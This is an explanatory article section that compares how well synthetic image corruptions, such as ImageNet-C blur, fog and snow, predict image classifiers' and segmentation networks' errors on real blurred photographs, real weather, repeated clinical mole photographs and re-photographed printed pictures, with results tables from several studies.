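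| Network | Error, ImageNet | Error, artificial blur | Error, blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

The first and fifth networks have the same design, and the fifth has slightly higher error on held-out images. But its error on blurred photographs is 7 points lower, a difference that results on artificially blurred images predicted. Across all ten networks, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.9 between error on artificial blur and error on real blur.

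The gain carried over to photographs but was only roughly a third as large, falling from 20 points on artificial blur to 7. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would correctly choose the fifth network but greatly overestimate how much it would improve results on photographs.

With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these results can't show whether AugMix or DeepAugment does better. The photographs also have no sharp counterparts. Blurred photographs may show different objects than sharp ones, or be taken from further away, so this comparison can't show how much of the 58.7% error is due to the blur itself.

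### Drawings, shop fronts and foreign streets

DeepAugment also helped on images quite unlike the distortions it produces. ImageNet-R, another set from Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the original photographs in these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on renditions to 53.2% and left the error on photographs almost unchanged, at 8.0%.

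Taori and colleagues confirmed the result with their own measure. The same ResNet-50 did better than expected on ImageNet-R, by 10.2 points, but not on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Across all the specially trained networks, robustness to corruption again correlated only weakly with robustness to renditions (0.35). The correlation rose to 0.76 when they left out networks trained on extra data or against worst-case pixel changes. Networks often rely on texture, which both corruptions and paintings disturb, so this reliance is a plausible common cause of both kinds of failure.

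Training on altered images did little to help when the objects themselves were different. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of business from Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Ordinary training gave an error of 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. The French error was 55.4% with the augmentation method AugMix and 59.1% with another, DeepAugment. Pictures from an older camera raised the ordinary network's error by only 1.4 points.

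Distorting a picture of a Mexican pharmacy doesn't show what a French one looks like, but generative models could in principle supply some of this missing variety. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with gradually increasing changes, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of benchmark images and ImageNet photographs. The network improved on a set of real images with a similar shift and lost no significant accuracy on ImageNet. This is evidence that the generated changes have something in common with real ones, but the experiment tested their value for training, not whether they predict particular failures.

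### Real fog, snow and darkness

The closest newer test of artificial weather is *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025). It tested segmentation networks, which label each pixel as road, car or something else, and which had all trained on the same collection of street pictures. It applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the middle severity, to held-out pictures from that collection. It then compared the networks' scores on these with their scores on photographs of similar streets taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

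| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions together | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The first row does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that testers no longer need to photograph bad conditions. They correlated the raw scores without correcting for how well each network did on clean pictures, so the 0.76 correlation may largely show that better networks do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to avoid this problem.

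The low correlations are more striking because they were not corrected for the classifiers' general quality, which should raise all of them. Even so, performance on artificial fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog, perhaps partly because the ImageNet-C fog program ignores distance. Frost, a semi-transparent layer of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog program did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

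Artificial snow gave the highest correlation even though it looked quite different from real snow. How convincing an alteration looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it ranks networks correctly. These results are for segmentation, and classifiers could behave differently because they can often recognise an object from a small visible part.

### Two photographs of the same mole

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built networks that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The networks matched or beat dermatologists on the usual measures. The researchers then tested the networks on altered images and on repeated photographs.

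One test set came from 101 skin lesions that patients' doctors had referred for diagnosis by photograph. The main network gave each picture a probability of melanoma, and any value above 20.9% counted as positive. At this threshold, the network detected about the same share of melanomas as dermatologists did.

Rotating or mirroring the picture, or adjusting its brightness or contrast, changed the network's result for 16 of the 101 lesions (16%). For 79 lesions, the clinic had taken several photographs during the same visit, for instance from different angles or at different magnifications. The network gave conflicting results for 24 of these lesions (30%).

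The second result is stronger evidence than almost any test with altered images can give. A lesion does not turn from a mole into a melanoma between two photographs, so if the classifier's predictions for them conflict, at least one is wrong. No program has edited the photographs, so no edit could have damaged them or made their labels wrong. A photograph may be out of focus, but this also happens with real photographs taken in clinics.

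The 16% and the 30% are not directly comparable, because the repeated photographs differed in more than rotation and lighting, and the chance of conflicting results grows with the number of versions of each lesion. The percentages also don't show whether the same lesions got conflicting results in both tests. If they did, a clinic could rotate a single photograph by computer and treat any change in the result as a reason to take another photograph or ask a doctor. Otherwise, the rotated copies would be a poor substitute for a second photograph.

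Most alterations had little effect. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was 1.4 percentage points, so a result was most likely to change if the probability was near the threshold. Simple alterations caused errors on 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. Young and colleagues found this surprising because training had included the same kinds of alteration. They also tried averaging the network's outputs over several altered copies of each picture, but this did not improve its ability to separate melanomas from moles.

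### Photographing the same picture again

Researchers can also run a controlled version of the test with a camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times. They switched the ceiling lights on or off and varied the sensor's sensitivity, the exposure time and the lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. In all the photographs of a given picture, the object and its position in the frame stay the same, and the noise, blur and darkness come from a real camera instead of a formula.

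To see whether corruption training helps with such photographs, Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 1,000 pictures in several ways:

| Further training | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet-C | Accuracy, ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and mirroring only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With digital augmentation, including AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
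| Half the pictures replaced by retaken photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Digital augmentation raised accuracy by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and slightly lowered it on ImageNet-ES, the set of retaken photographs. Training on retaken photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but hardly at all on ImageNet-C. Judging by this table, the two sets measure different weaknesses.

In the same study, however, a published ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment from the start scored 61.4% on photographs taken at manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap was larger at automatic settings, 53.3% against 32.2%. The study lists the augmented network as having also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so augmentation may not account for the whole difference. But brief training on 1,000 pictures is also a weak test of augmentation.

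Models with similar held-out accuracy, including newer models, can differ in accuracy on the retaken photographs. The large models OpenCLIP and DINOv2 both classified 94.7% of the original pictures correctly, but on photographs taken with automatic exposure, OpenCLIP scored 79.1% and DINOv2 84.3%. The accuracies of two smaller networks, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B0, differed by half a percentage point on the originals and by ten points on the photographs.

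Real photographs can be invalid tests too. With the lights on, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 79.0% of the pictures at the best camera setting and 4.5% at the worst, and some pictures no longer showed the features needed to recognise the object. An average over all settings therefore mixes the classifier's own failures with errors on pictures in which little is visible, as do results at the top severities of ImageNet-C.

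### When the set-up causes the failures

A screen also gives off its own light, which most objects don't. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs of printed pictures, and used it to test Lens, a program that chooses the camera settings at which a classifier is most confident. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which describes both sets, the new one has six kinds of lighting instead of two.

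In November 2026, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of the 1,000 pictures and printed and photographed them again in four ways. They kept the lights, the camera and the range of settings the same, and varied only the size of the print and the zoom. A picture 500 pixels wide came out about 2 cm wide in the small version, while every large print was 13 cm wide. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifier set-ups on the same 20 pictures:

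| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Released with ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Accuracy with automatic exposure rises by 34 points between the second row and the last, although the lighting and the subject are the same. Many of the failures on small prints must therefore come from lost detail and printing flaws, which would not appear in a photograph of a real dog. The released photographs are harder to compare with the rest because the lighting and the camera were different, but they were visibly darker and blurrier.

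The set-up also changed the conclusion about Lens. It beats automatic exposure by more than 20 points on the released photographs but is slightly behind in all four new versions. Its advantage therefore depends on how the pictures were printed and framed, though twenty pictures are too few to show that Lens never helps.

Yuan and colleagues also did a small trial without printing. They photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars under three kinds of light. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 recognised the object half the time, but it gave the right answer with at least one manual setting for every combination of object and light. This suggests that exposure caused many of the errors, though with 288 settings, some of the right answers may have been luck.
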